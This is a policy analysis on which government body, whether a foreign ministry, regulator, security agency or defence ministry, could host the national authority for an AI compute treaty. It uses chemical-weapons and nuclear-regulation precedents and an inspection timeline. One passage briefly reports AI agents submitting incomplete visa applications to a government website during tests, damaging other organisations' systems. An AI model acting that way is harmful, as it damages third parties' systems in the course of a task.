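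Arms control offers a precedent. In 1988, the US Department of Defense set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to receive Soviet inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gate of a private rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, for 13 years. The agency's escorts had to satisfy them that the plant wasn't making banned missiles, without revealing the plant's other work. Resident inspectors at an AI data centre would need similar escorts. Some of the inspectors might also work for a rival's intelligence service, and a security agency is better able than a regulator to check their names.

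American security agencies are already moving closer to AI companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs the National Security Agency (NSA) and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies. These may cover threat intelligence, staff vetting, exercises in which friendly attackers test a system, and the physical security of data centres. An agency that has helped a company secure its data centres will have some idea which areas an inspector can visit without learning too much.

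A security agency may also have intelligence to check declarations against. Satellite images might show large cooling units on an undeclared warehouse, or an informant might report that 5,000 chips reached a country whose register lists 3,000. But a national authority mainly compiles its own country's declaration, and many democracies restrict what their foreign intelligence services may collect at home. Foreign intelligence would be more useful when the government was deciding whether to ask another state for a clarification.

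### Defence ministries under the CWC

Bolivia and Algeria are the clearest examples of countries whose chemical weapons authorities have a defence connection. The OPCW's 2008 note lists the Bolivian authority's secretariat in the defence ministry. The executive secretary of the Algerian committee holds a post in the defence ministry, which suggests that the ministry runs the committee but doesn't prove it.

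Having chemical weapons does not explain these choices well. Eight states have declared stockpiles to the OPCW, and neither Bolivia nor Algeria is among them. Two of the eight, India and the United States, put their authorities outside the defence ministry. Algeria may have had old military sites in mind, though this is a guess based on France's testing of chemical weapons at B2-Namous in the Algerian Sahara into the 1970s.

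Nor does a government need a defence host in order to open its military sites, as the OPCW's inspections at Porton Down show.

A simpler explanation may be that armies have expertise in chemical weapons. The OPCW's model decree requires the national authority's secretariat to advise its board on a national programme for protection against chemical weapons. The armed forces usually have the masks, detectors and people trained to use them. In a country with little chemical industry, the defence ministry could well be the only ministry with such specialists.

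Defence ministries would have a stronger claim to host the national authority for an AI treaty than for the CWC. The CWC bans chemical weapons for everybody, so a member state's army shouldn't have any new ones to hide. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs would still let armed forces use AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and much else, so they would have lawful secrets in the same kind of building that inspectors visit.

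### France's AI institute

France treats AI safety partly as a matter of national defence. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025, according to LNE (2025). INESIA's four members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government team of experts on digital regulation.

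The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which acts for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly lead INESIA, according to the government announcement reprinted in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*. The government brought INESIA's four members together without creating a new legal entity, so the institute could hardly hold powers over companies in its own name. If France wanted a security host for an AI treaty, the SGDSN would therefore be the more plausible choice.

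The SGDSN coordinates the work of ministries, a little like India's Cabinet Secretariat, and is not an intelligence service. Its remit covers defence, nuclear deterrence, military planning and counter-terrorism, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The organisation chart in its *Rapport d’activité 2024* includes units for non-proliferation, arms exports and the protection of secrets, so some of its staff already work on problems like those an AI treaty would bring.

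INESIA's plans are more civilian than its leadership might suggest. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. One would provide testing tools to the French regulators, at least 16 of them, that enforce the EU's AI Act, and another would examine the risks of AI agents. The defence ministry's AI agency contributes to a project, led by ANSSI, on testing the security of products that use AI. LeMagIT also points out that for the most serious risks, such as AI that helps to make biological weapons, outsiders generally have to accept the developers' own assessments. France's testers would need to be able to assess these risks themselves before they could contradict a company in front of an inspectorate.

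In October 2026, President Macron devoted a defence council to AI. The SGDSN prepares these councils, which bring together senior ministers and military chiefs. Macron's office described AI as a strategic field on a level with nuclear technology and space, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*.

However, a president's attention evidently doesn't give an agency the right to enter a data centre, and ANSSI was still waiting for parliament to extend its powers over companies. A bill to implement an EU cybersecurity directive would subject about 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors, up from six now, to security rules, and ANSSI would check them. They would have to report incidents within 24 hours, and the most critical could be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. The EU's deadline was October 2024, but two years later the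 leaders of the National Assembly took the bill off the agenda the day before the debate. Clubic notes that the bill might cover AI developers, because a committee added software publishers to it.

### Italy's cybersecurity agency and the US Department of Energy

Italy has given its National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) some of the powers that ANSSI lacks. Law 132 of September 2025 made ACN the market surveillance authority and single point of contact under the AI Act, with power to inspect and impose penalties. A separate digital agency is responsible for the organisations that test AI systems. ACN answers to the prime minister, who can settle disputes between ministries faster than most regulators could.

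Italy's choice of ACN is an exception among EU governments. Enforcing the AI Act will give the agency no more experience at defence sites than it gives regulators in other EU countries.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to put AI evaluation in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. They introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the department before release. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

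The department has scientists with security clearances, some of the world's largest supercomputers and experience with inspectors, having opened stores of surplus nuclear weapons material to the IAEA in the 1990s. A drawback is that it also develops AI. The White House memorandum instructs it to build AI capabilities for national security missions, including through partnerships with private companies, so it could end up testing its own partners' models. The bill concerns model testing, so a treaty would still need somebody to count the chips.

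### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has put his intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October 2026 he named Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, head of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Director coordinates the American intelligence agencies and advises the president.

Clayton is a lawyer who knows regulation, though he is not an AI specialist. From 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets and brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in that time, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. His three deputies are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

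The Force has little legal basis of its own. Trump announced it on social media, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that he had not said what powers it would have. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites The Wall Street Journal, which obtained the Force's charter, and reports that the charter requires the Force to recommend ways of strengthening the government's response to incidents "under existing authorities".

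The Force's main task is to report to the president within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. One question for the report is whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. It is unclear whether the Force will continue after the report.

Clayton already gives companies instructions. After AI agents from Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests, he said the government had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). A company that depends on the administration's goodwill will probably comply. But if it refused, the Force would apparently have to ask another body to punish it.

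That body might be the Department of Justice, which announced a task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will organise the department's civil and criminal AI cases and be its main contact with Clayton's group. Investigators may have to notify the Justice task force before they open a case, so Clayton's group does not appear to control prosecutions. Congress would have to give the Force its own powers before it could do a national authority's work with companies.

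### Intelligence work and treaty openness

Clayton's two jobs also show why other governments might object to a security host. The June memorandum requires the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including chips, servers, data centres and models, as well as foreign AI policies that threaten American interests. That covers much of what a Chinese chip register would contain. If he also ran the national authority, he would be responsible both for spying on Chinese data centres and for assuring Chinese inspectors that the American register was complete.

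The assurance might be true, and foreign ministries use intelligence too. Officials would feel the conflict more in small decisions. When an inspector asks for an extra power reading, a treaty official only needs to know whether the treaty allows it. An intelligence officer will also wonder what the request reveals about the other side's methods, and may want to examine the inspector's laptop. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, member states do the monitoring, so an intelligence agency that hosted the authority could also try to place its own officers on the teams that visit a rival's data centres.

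In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations Special Commission, which was inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made this accusation hard to dismiss. The Security Council replaced the commission that December, partly because of the spying but also because the inspectors had left Iraq a year earlier, shortly before American and British air strikes. The case concerned an inspectorate rather than a national authority, but it shows how a government that wants to keep inspectors out can use evidence of spying.

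Secrecy creates a different problem at home, because a company that appeals against a fine for hiding chips will want to see the evidence. If that evidence is an intercepted call, the agency may drop the case rather than reveal the source, and a guilty company escapes the fine. An innocent company might never find out why the agency suspected it.

Parliaments do examine security agencies. The French Sénat reviewed the SGDSN's budget for 2026, which rose by €23 million to €318 million, and a committee of the Assemblée nationale has questioned the director of ANSSI. Legislators learn from such reviews what an agency spends and what its director is willing to discuss in public, but they are less likely to learn that a declaration left out a data centre.

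A security agency could publish the number of clusters and inspections while keeping the addresses secret, as the British chemical authority publishes figures without revealing formulas, but it might not do so unless the law required it. Even the rules for AI in American security agencies are partly secret, because the June memorandum provides for a classified annex. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

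The agency may also want the systems that the treaty restricts. The memorandum directs American security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to plan new high-security computing facilities. Nearly all of these facilities would have to go on the draft treaty's register. The agency would then declare its own computers and judge whether that declaration was complete.

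A pause order would test its loyalties more severely. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or change it substantially without the government's approval. If the treaty's technical body ordered a pause in training the next version of such a system, the officials enforcing the order might work for the customer waiting for the model. A defence ministry has the same conflict when it oversees its own weapons, but the conflict is weaker under the CWC because the ministry has no lawful use for a chemical weapon.

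### Whether a cybersecurity agency avoids these problems

One reply is that a civilian cybersecurity agency protects secrets rather than stealing them. ANSSI grew out of a code-making and code-breaking service set up in Algiers in 1943, but it now secures the state's computer systems and advises operators of vital infrastructure, according to another committee record of the Assemblée nationale. Italy separated cybersecurity from intelligence more firmly in 2021, when it created ACN outside the intelligence services and gave it cybersecurity work previously done by the department that coordinates those services. Such an agency has vetted staff and secure computers, but no orders to spy on foreign data centres. It is also less likely than a defence ministry to be impatient for the next military model.

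Other governments might still doubt the separation. The SGDSN's staff figures for 2024 cover roughly 1,640 people, including 696 in ANSSI and 302 in the GIC, the unit that carries out telephone taps and other surveillance for the French intelligence services. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A Chinese official could not tell from either organisation chart which files the cybersecurity and intelligence staff share.

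The two kinds of work also overlap. Suppose ANSSI finds a flaw in the tamper-proof cameras the inspectorate has installed in data centres worldwide. For the treaty to work, ANSSI would need to report the flaw at once, before somebody uses it to hide a training run. French intelligence would have a reason to keep the flaw secret, because it might let them spy through the cameras in rival countries' data centres. A law could oblige ANSSI to report every such flaw to the inspectorate, but other states could not easily check that it complied.

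A stricter separation would make the agency more acceptable abroad, but ACN would lose access to intelligence it could use to check declarations, which is part of the reason for choosing it. Its officials would need the defence ministry's permission to enter a hall rented by the air force, as a regulator's would. Cybersecurity specialists know how to protect a model's weights from intruders, but they may not be able to tell whether a company has understated a training total. They would still have their clearances and secure computers, but another host could acquire these with time and money.

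Another ministry could also host the authority and borrow escorts from a security agency for the sensitive sites. Under the missile treaty, Pentagon staff dealt with Moscow's inspectors at Magna, but they weren't the American focal point for the treaty. Notifications went through a centre in the State Department.

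## Whether legal powers must sit with the body that answers to the inspectorate

The United States divided the jobs of answering to the inspectorate and dealing with the companies under the missile treaty, but much of the dispute over hosts assumes that one office has to do both. Supporters of a regulator object that diplomats can't enter a data centre, while supporters of a foreign ministry object that a regulator can't answer an accusation. Both groups assume that choosing the host also decides who holds the powers over companies.

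Experience with the CWC suggests that the body that answers to the inspectorate need not hold the legal powers itself. Tanzman and Kellman compared national laws in 2000 and found that Australia, Sweden, Romania, Norway and Malta had given their authorities broad powers. The Czech Republic, Latvia, Argentina, Belarus and South Korea had divided the powers among specialised agencies that worked with the authority. Australia and Belarus had both put the authority under the foreign ministry but assigned the powers differently, so the choice of host ministry did not determine which officials had the right to enter a plant.

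### One central office or several

Tanzman and Kellman use Sweden as their example of strong centralisation. Sweden made its National Inspectorate of Strategic Products, which controls exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, responsible for all the administration the convention requires. Tanzman and Kellman regard the convention's many duties as parts of one effort, so they expect a single office to make responsibility clear and enforcement stronger.

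A central office can also compare documents. Suppose a company has registered 20 AI chips and then reports a month-long training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, that run would need nearly 200 chips. An office that holds both the chip register and the training report can ask where the rest are. If one ministry keeps the register and another receives the reports, each document looks normal by itself.

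Even Sweden separates the inspectorate that holds the legal powers from the ministers who answer to other governments, because Swedish ministers may not tell an agency how to decide an individual case.

Belarus made its foreign ministry the national authority, but with the job of "coordinating" other agencies. According to Tanzman and Kellman, the ministry had to make all decisions jointly with the appropriate agencies. They list eight: the ministries of external economic relations, the interior, defence and finance, the customs and state security committees, the commander of the border troops, and the state chemicals and petroleum company.

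Dividing the work among existing ministries avoids creating an office that duplicates what they do. The justice ministry already prosecutes people, and the foreign ministry already issues visas. Finland even divided export licensing between two ministries. In 2000, a company needed permission from the defence ministry to export most Schedule 1 chemicals, and from the trade and industry ministry to export Schedule 2 chemicals and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Both ministries had licensing staff before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed.

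Belarus divided the decisions as well as the work. Customs officers can check shipments and the police can investigate crimes without waiting for each other, but if the foreign ministry needs the agreement of several agencies before it can act, any of them can cause a delay by not answering. The text of the law doesn't show how often this happened, and for many decisions only one or two agencies may have counted as appropriate.

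Finland avoided this problem by making one ministry answer for work that four bodies share. Its act, which Tanzman and Kellman use as a model for other countries, gives the foreign ministry "supreme responsibility" for how the convention is applied and supervised. The ministry may assign inspection tasks to VERIFIN, the Helsinki laboratory. The trade and industry ministry supervises exports, and the medicines agency licenses work with Schedule 1 chemicals.

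### The United States and France

The American arrangement has three layers of rules. The top layer is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The act requires the president to designate the State Department as the national authority and makes the secretary of state its director. The department is the focal point and carries out the act with a group that includes the secretaries of commerce, defence and energy and the attorney general. Congress let the president decide which agencies would write the detailed regulations.

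In June 1999, President Clinton divided legal powers among several agencies. Under *Executive Order 13128* (Federal Register, 1999), the Department of Commerce writes the rules on what companies must report, but the State Department sets the date for issuing them and must approve them first. Commerce can obtain and execute warrants, take away a company's export privileges and conduct most penalty proceedings. The State Department, in coordination with the other agencies, decides whether disclosing a company's confidential information would be in the national interest. Agencies refer possible chemical weapons crimes to the FBI, which must keep the referring agency informed.

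The regulations, rather than the order, assign the job of accompanying inspectors to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. According to BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the bureau leads, hosts and escorts every inspection under these regulations. BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* specifies that a Commerce official always heads the American team.

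That official has authority beyond escorting the inspectors. He or she judges whether a request to see a particular room or record is reasonable, and can agree to extend the inspection. Afterwards, the inspectors present their preliminary findings in writing, and the American team leader comments on them officially. The convention's Verification Annex, in the text published by the OPCW, requires a representative of the inspected state to countersign the findings. Commerce therefore handles communication with the inspectorate about the plant, leaving matters concerning the country as a whole to the State Department.

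The State Department also has one legal power over companies. An inspection can take place only after the department issues a written notice to the plant's owner and operator. If the department forgot to issue the notice, it would delay an inspection that Commerce was ready to lead. The regulations address part of this risk by letting Commerce, or, failing that, the FBI, post the notice at the plant when officials can't deliver it.

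France also leaves relations with the OPCW to the foreign minister, but it divides the domestic work among the ministers responsible for industry, defence, the interior and customs. Which ministry oversees a site depends on whether the site is civilian or military, so ministries could dispute who oversees one that is both. An American chemical company, by contrast, deals mainly with the Department of Commerce, whatever it makes.

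The two foreign ministries also become involved at different stages. The State Department approves the reporting rules, so it can object to a badly designed form before companies fill it in. The French foreign minister receives finished figures. He can send back a figure that looks wrong, but he may accept it if the deadline is only a few days away.

The American arrangement took a long time to set up. The convention took effect in April 1997, and members had 30 days to make their first declarations of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Congress passed the act in October 1998, and the president's order followed eight months later, so American companies had no reporting rules for more than two years. A single authority would also have had to wait for the act, but it might have avoided some of the eight-month delay afterward if Congress had named it in the act and given it the powers directly.

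### Powers a host has and powers a law can give it

Commerce already controlled exports of many sensitive goods and knew the companies that made them. But the legal authority to require declarations and inspections from industry comes from the 1998 act, according to BIS's *About the CWC*. The president could base some restrictions on chemical imports on older emergency legislation, but Commerce could not have used its export controls to open US factories to foreign inspectors.

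Since the powers were new, Congress could have given them to any department. An official's right to enter a building comes from a statute that names the official, the kind of building and the purpose, and a legislature can name an official of the foreign ministry. Australia's office is the clearest example. The act published by the Australian Government (2014) covers permits, record keeping, the director's requests for information and inspections by national inspectors, and it gives all of these powers to an office in the foreign affairs department.

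The Australian act has a section headed "Compliance purpose". The most likely shortcoming of a regulator's existing powers is that they were granted for a different purpose. For example, a safety inspector may enter a data centre to check the fire exits. If she also counts the chips and passes the number to a treaty body, the company can argue that she used her power for something parliament never authorised, and a court might cancel any resulting fine.

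Another possible gap is that a national inspector's warrant card doesn't cover the foreign inspector beside her, which is why Ireland's regulator can issue certificates to OPCW staff. Denmark's law, another source for Tanzman and Kellman's model, gives powers to the international team and its escorts together. They may look at databases, interview employees, take samples, stop and check goods leaving the site, and leave measuring instruments behind.

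A regulator may also be unable to share the data it collects with a foreign inspectorate, because many regulators have a duty to keep company data secret from outsiders. German law therefore expressly allows the responsible agency to send data to the OPCW where the convention requires it. Canadian law protects information obtained under the convention but makes an exception for disclosures that give effect to it. Without such a clause, an AI regulator could compile a complete chip register but have no right to submit it to the inspectorate.

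A regulator might thus need much the same new statute as a foreign ministry, but it would bring experience in using the powers. Its staff know how to write an urgent warrant application that a judge will accept, and how to record evidence so that it survives an appeal. Parliament can quickly give a foreign ministry the power of entry, but the ministry's officials would still have to learn these skills, or the government would have to transfer people who had them.

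Some limits apply to every host. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Under the chemical regulations, a company may likewise refuse an inspection, and Commerce must then apply for a warrant. The State Department would have to do the same if Congress gave it the job. Tanzman and Kellman's model, which draws on Canadian law, allows inspection without a warrant only when there are grounds for one but the situation is too urgent to obtain it.

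### A 48-hour notice at a data centre

How much a split arrangement matters depends largely on how much warning the inspectorate gives. Under the CWC, this varies with the type of site:

| Site or inspection | Minimum notice | The period ends when inspectors reach |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, first inspection | 72 hours | the country |
| Schedule 1, later inspections | 24 hours | the country |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | the plant |
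| Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours | the plant |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours | the point of entry |

The 48-hour period for Schedule 2 plants and the 120-hour period for unlisted organic chemicals are both in the Verification Annex. Acts Online's *Notification of inspection* reproduces the paragraph containing the 120-hour period. The other periods in the table come from the American regulations.

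National websites often simplify these rules. Singapore Customs' *Notification Period* and a guide by India's National Authority CWC both list 24, 48 and 120 hours without explaining when each period ends. The annex allows up to 12 hours for the journey from the point of entry to the site, so a Schedule 1 plant given 24 hours' notice may not see the inspectors for 36 hours.

Suppose an AI treaty adopted the 48-hour rule for Schedule 2 plants. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the inspectorate gives notice that its team will arrive at a data centre at 6 p.m. on Sunday. The company, worried about its customers' data, refuses to let the team in.

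The table compares a single authority with a split arrangement in which the foreign ministry is the focal point and a regulator holds the powers. Some of the times follow real rules for chemical inspections. The annex gives a government one hour to acknowledge the notice. *Notification, duration and frequency of inspections*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the State Department six hours to send the company written notice and the company four hours to consent. The case and the times marked with an asterisk are invented for illustration.

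| Step | Single authority | Split arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice arrives | Hour 0 | Hour 0 |
| Government acknowledges it | Hour 1 | Hour 1 |
| Company receives the notice | Hour 1* | Hour 6 |
| Time for consent runs out | Hour 5 | Hour 10 |
| Officials apply for a warrant | Hour 6* | Hour 11* |
| Judge grants the warrant | Hour 12* | Hour 17* |
| Escorts reach the data centre | Hour 24* | Hour 29* |
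| Inspectors land | Hour 36* | Hour 36* |
| Inspectors reach the data centre | Hour 48 | Hour 48 |

With a single authority, the duty officer acknowledges the notice and contacts the company by 7 p.m. on Friday. The company has until 11 p.m. to consent. The authority's lawyers apply to a judge at midnight and get the warrant at 6 a.m. on Saturday. The authority's escorts reach the data centre that evening, a full day before the inspectors.

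In the split arrangement, the foreign ministry also acknowledges the notice by 7 p.m. but takes the full six hours to write to the company and alert the regulator. The company's time runs out at 4 a.m. on Saturday, and the regulator gets its warrant at 11 a.m. Its escorts arrive at 11 p.m., 19 hours before the inspectors. The split adds five hours, but this delay doesn't affect the inspectors.

If the foreign ministry's duty officer instead acknowledges the notice and leaves the rest for Monday, the regulator learns of the inspection on Sunday evening, when the company calls to ask about the inspectors at its gate. The regulator still has to ask for consent, wait four hours and find a judge. By the time it has a warrant, the inspectors have spent most of the night outside, and nobody can say what the company did with its computers in the meantime.

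In this example, the regulator needs 11 hours to get a warrant after it hears of the inspection: four for the company's answer, one to prepare the application and six for the judge. With 48 hours' notice, it must hear within the first 37 hours. If the foreign ministry takes six hours to pass on the notice, there are 31 hours to spare. With 24 hours' notice at the gate, that margin shrinks to seven hours, and with 12 hours' notice the regulator would have to hear within the first hour. A single authority could barely meet that deadline if its duty officer acted quickly.

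Resident inspectors would give no notice. If one of them asks to see a server room at 3 a.m., neither arrangement would leave time to get a warrant. The company would have to agree to such visits beforehand, perhaps as a condition of its permit to run the cluster, or the government would need somebody on site with the power to let the inspectors in. The chemical rules offer little help here, because an American company can refuse an inspection even if the government has already agreed with the OPCW on how inspections at the company's plant will run.

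### Where splits fail

The most obvious risk of a split is a forgotten notice, as in the example, and the usual remedy is a deadline in law. South Korea requires its authority to inform the other offices concerned "without delay". The American limit of six hours is more useful because a supervisor can check whether it was met, although the regulations weaken it by adding "or as soon as possible thereafter". Meeting a deadline also requires a duty officer at weekends.

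The treaty could remove the handover by letting each government register two addresses, so that the inspectorate would notify the focal point and the regulator at the same time. Similarly, the Verification Annex already requires the OPCW to notify both states simultaneously when a plant belongs to one member state but stands on the territory of another. The focal point would still send the acknowledgement, but the regulator could start work without waiting for it.

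Documents can also be delayed after the inspection. The inspectors have ten days to write their final report, and it must reach the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection, with any comments from the state attached. In the United States, the Commerce Department forwards the report to the company, which gets at least seven working days to respond. The department then considers the response when commenting on the report. These steps fit within the 30 days if no one holds the report for a week.

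Disputes over jurisdiction are harder to fix with a deadline, because each office may sincerely believe the site belongs to another. The American chemical regulations exclude facilities of the defence and energy departments, and any other agency can exclude its own by notifying the State Department. A facility belongs to an agency if the agency owns or leases it and also operates it, directly or through a contractor. If the government owns a building but leases it to a company that decides how to use it, the regulations apply to the company.

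Under the same test, a hall that the air force leases and runs in a commercial data centre would fall outside Commerce's rules. If the air force only bought computing time from a cloud company, the hall would probably remain Commerce's responsibility, even though its machines would hold military secrets. The test would determine who leads the inspection, but Commerce would still have to ask the air force what the inspectors may see. A government could settle who leads earlier by naming one responsible office for each cluster in the chip register and giving the regulator every cluster that no other office has claimed.

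It also helps to decide in advance what happens if an office doesn't reply. Under the State Department's rule on chemical samples, reproduced by Lexaris, a company must provide a sample the inspectors request unless a lead agency advises the department otherwise, so the sampling goes ahead if the agency is slow. In Belarus, where agencies had to decide together, an agency that didn't reply could have delayed a decision. The American default suits routine requests, but it would be dangerous for requests to copy a model's weights, because an agency that missed the message could not undo the disclosure.

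The hardest failure to prevent is that nobody with power over the company feels responsible to the inspectorate. OPCW inspectors must report how well the state cooperated. If cooperation with the national authority was poor, the director-general has to ask the state for clarification, even if another office caused the problem. In the United States, the State Department would have to explain why a Commerce team had arrived late. The State Department can approve Commerce's regulations in advance, but the executive order gives Commerce the power to obtain warrants. Finland's law at least makes clear which ministry has to explain, though it can't make another ministry act quickly.

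A back-up power would give the focal point more influence over the regulator. The law could provide that if the regulator had not contacted the company within six hours, the focal point's officials could contact the company and apply for the warrant themselves. They would seldom use the power, but the regulator would know that they could. The focal point would need a few trained people, who would cost much less than a second inspection service.

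Companies, too, can delay an inspection by going to court. Tanzman and Kellman's model borrows a British provision that prevents a company from using the courts to stop an inspection under a warrant while it is under way, though the company can sue afterwards. The provision would protect a single authority as much as a split one.

An order to pause a training run leaves the least time for handovers and has no close equivalent in routine chemical inspections. If the technical body under the draft by Scher and colleagues sent the order to a foreign ministry, and the ministry took six hours to pass it to the regulator, a run on 2,000 chips would add about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP in that time. That is more than four times the amount that makes a new run reportable. The law could instead oblige the company to stop as soon as the foreign ministry delivers the order. The ministry would then need only the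 power to deliver it, and the regulator could keep the power to use warrants and fines against a company that carried on.

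## Whether companies and other states would trust the host

A law can give an office the power to enter a data centre, but companies and other governments will still decide how far to trust it. Suppose a company discovers that its last chip report left out 300 H100s in a hall it had rented for a few months. It would like to call an official it knows, correct the figure in the next report and keep the hall's address out of as many files as possible. The other treaty states would want to be told at once, with the location and an explanation. They would worry most if the company were the country's largest AI developer, because its government would have the most reason to protect it.

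Companies will probably call the host less often if it reports every discrepancy to foreign governments the same day. They will tell it about more discrepancies if it settles them quietly, but a foreign government that later learns of one concealed error will doubt all the earlier declarations too.

Companies and other states share some interests. A company that has to stop its training at 10²⁴ FLOP wants to know that its foreign competitors have stopped too, and it will lose that assurance if other states leave the treaty because they don't believe the company's government. A treaty could also reduce the conflict between the two groups by letting a company correct an honest mistake without a fine, say within 14 days, provided that the correction goes to the inspectorate so that other states learn of the error.

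### The rule on promotion and oversight

Other states have particular reason to distrust a host that is also supposed to help the industry grow. In nuclear law, Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in Vienna in June 1994, requires "an effective separation" between the functions of a country's nuclear regulator and those of any body concerned with the "promotion or utilization" of nuclear energy (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994). Article 8(1) adds that the regulator must have adequate authority, competence, money and staff.

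The rule requires functions to be separate but doesn't mention ministries, so a government can claim to comply if the regulator is a distinct office under the same minister as the promoters. The convention has no inspectors to test that claim. Members report on their own compliance and discuss the reports at meetings held at least once every three years.

Applied to AI, the word "utilization" would exclude a defence ministry or an intelligence agency that runs large models, as well as a ministry that courts investors. Since almost every government office now uses AI, a treaty would have to define the word narrowly, perhaps as operating a computing cluster large enough that it must be declared.

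### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan had belonged to the convention since it took effect in 1996. In 2001, it nevertheless put its new regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission of ten people, including two scientists, two doctors, two lawyers and a local resident. They held 900 hours of hearings and made nine visits to nuclear plants. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports their conclusion that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The commission found that both had known since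 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the site. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave no specific order.

The ministry's other job sometimes affected NISA's work. In July 2011, the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it four years earlier to find people who would ask favourable questions at a public meeting on plutonium fuel.

A second, government-appointed inquiry also called for an independent regulator. The IAEA's 2015 report described a different fault, which moving NISA to another ministry would not have corrected. Several Japanese bodies shared responsibility for nuclear safety, and it was not fully clear which of them could issue binding instructions.

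In August 2011, Japan's government announced a plan to merge NISA, the nuclear safety regulator, with an advisory commission and put the new agency under the environment ministry. In September 2012, Parliament instead created a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry only for administrative purposes. In April 2013, the authority also took over nuclear safeguards from the science ministry, which promoted nuclear research, so Japan's treaty work and safety work were both separated from promotion.

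The new authority has been stricter. In November 2024, it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was the first time it had refused a restart under the standards it introduced after the accident. But almost any regulator would probably have become stricter after three meltdowns, so the comparison can't show how much the separation contributed.

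The industry ministry has also regained some influence. A 2023 law let it decide how long reactors may operate, although the authority still checks whether old ones are safe. The authority accepted the change, four votes to one. The parliamentary commission had warned in 2012 that changing names and people would not be enough to solve the problem.

### Carrigan's doubts about separation

The political scientist Christopher Carrigan tested the belief that a regulator does worse if it has other jobs in his dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012). He compared a broad set of American federal agencies, using the scores that the White House budget office gave their programmes. Regulators with another important function met their goals less well than other agencies. The result supports the critics of Japan's NISA, though those scores measure everyday performance and may be a poor guide to the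 risk of a rare disaster.

Carrigan also found that combining conflicting jobs can be better than dividing them, because the work may overlap even if the goals conflict. His later book, also called *Structured to Fail?*, gives the example of the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and sets monetary policy. After the financial crisis, the Fed's supporters argued that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set interest rates. An agency can reduce the conflict by putting its two jobs in separate divisions, but it then loses some of the benefit of having both.

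His main case is the Minerals Management Service, which leased American seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later, the interior secretary announced that he would split the agency into three because its missions conflicted.

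Carrigan doubted that this would help. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), the staff who collected the money worked in Colorado, while the safety staff were mostly near the Gulf of Mexico, particularly in Louisiana. The best-known misconduct, in which officials took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry, happened mainly on the revenue side. The two sides were already so far apart that they had trouble sharing oil production data.

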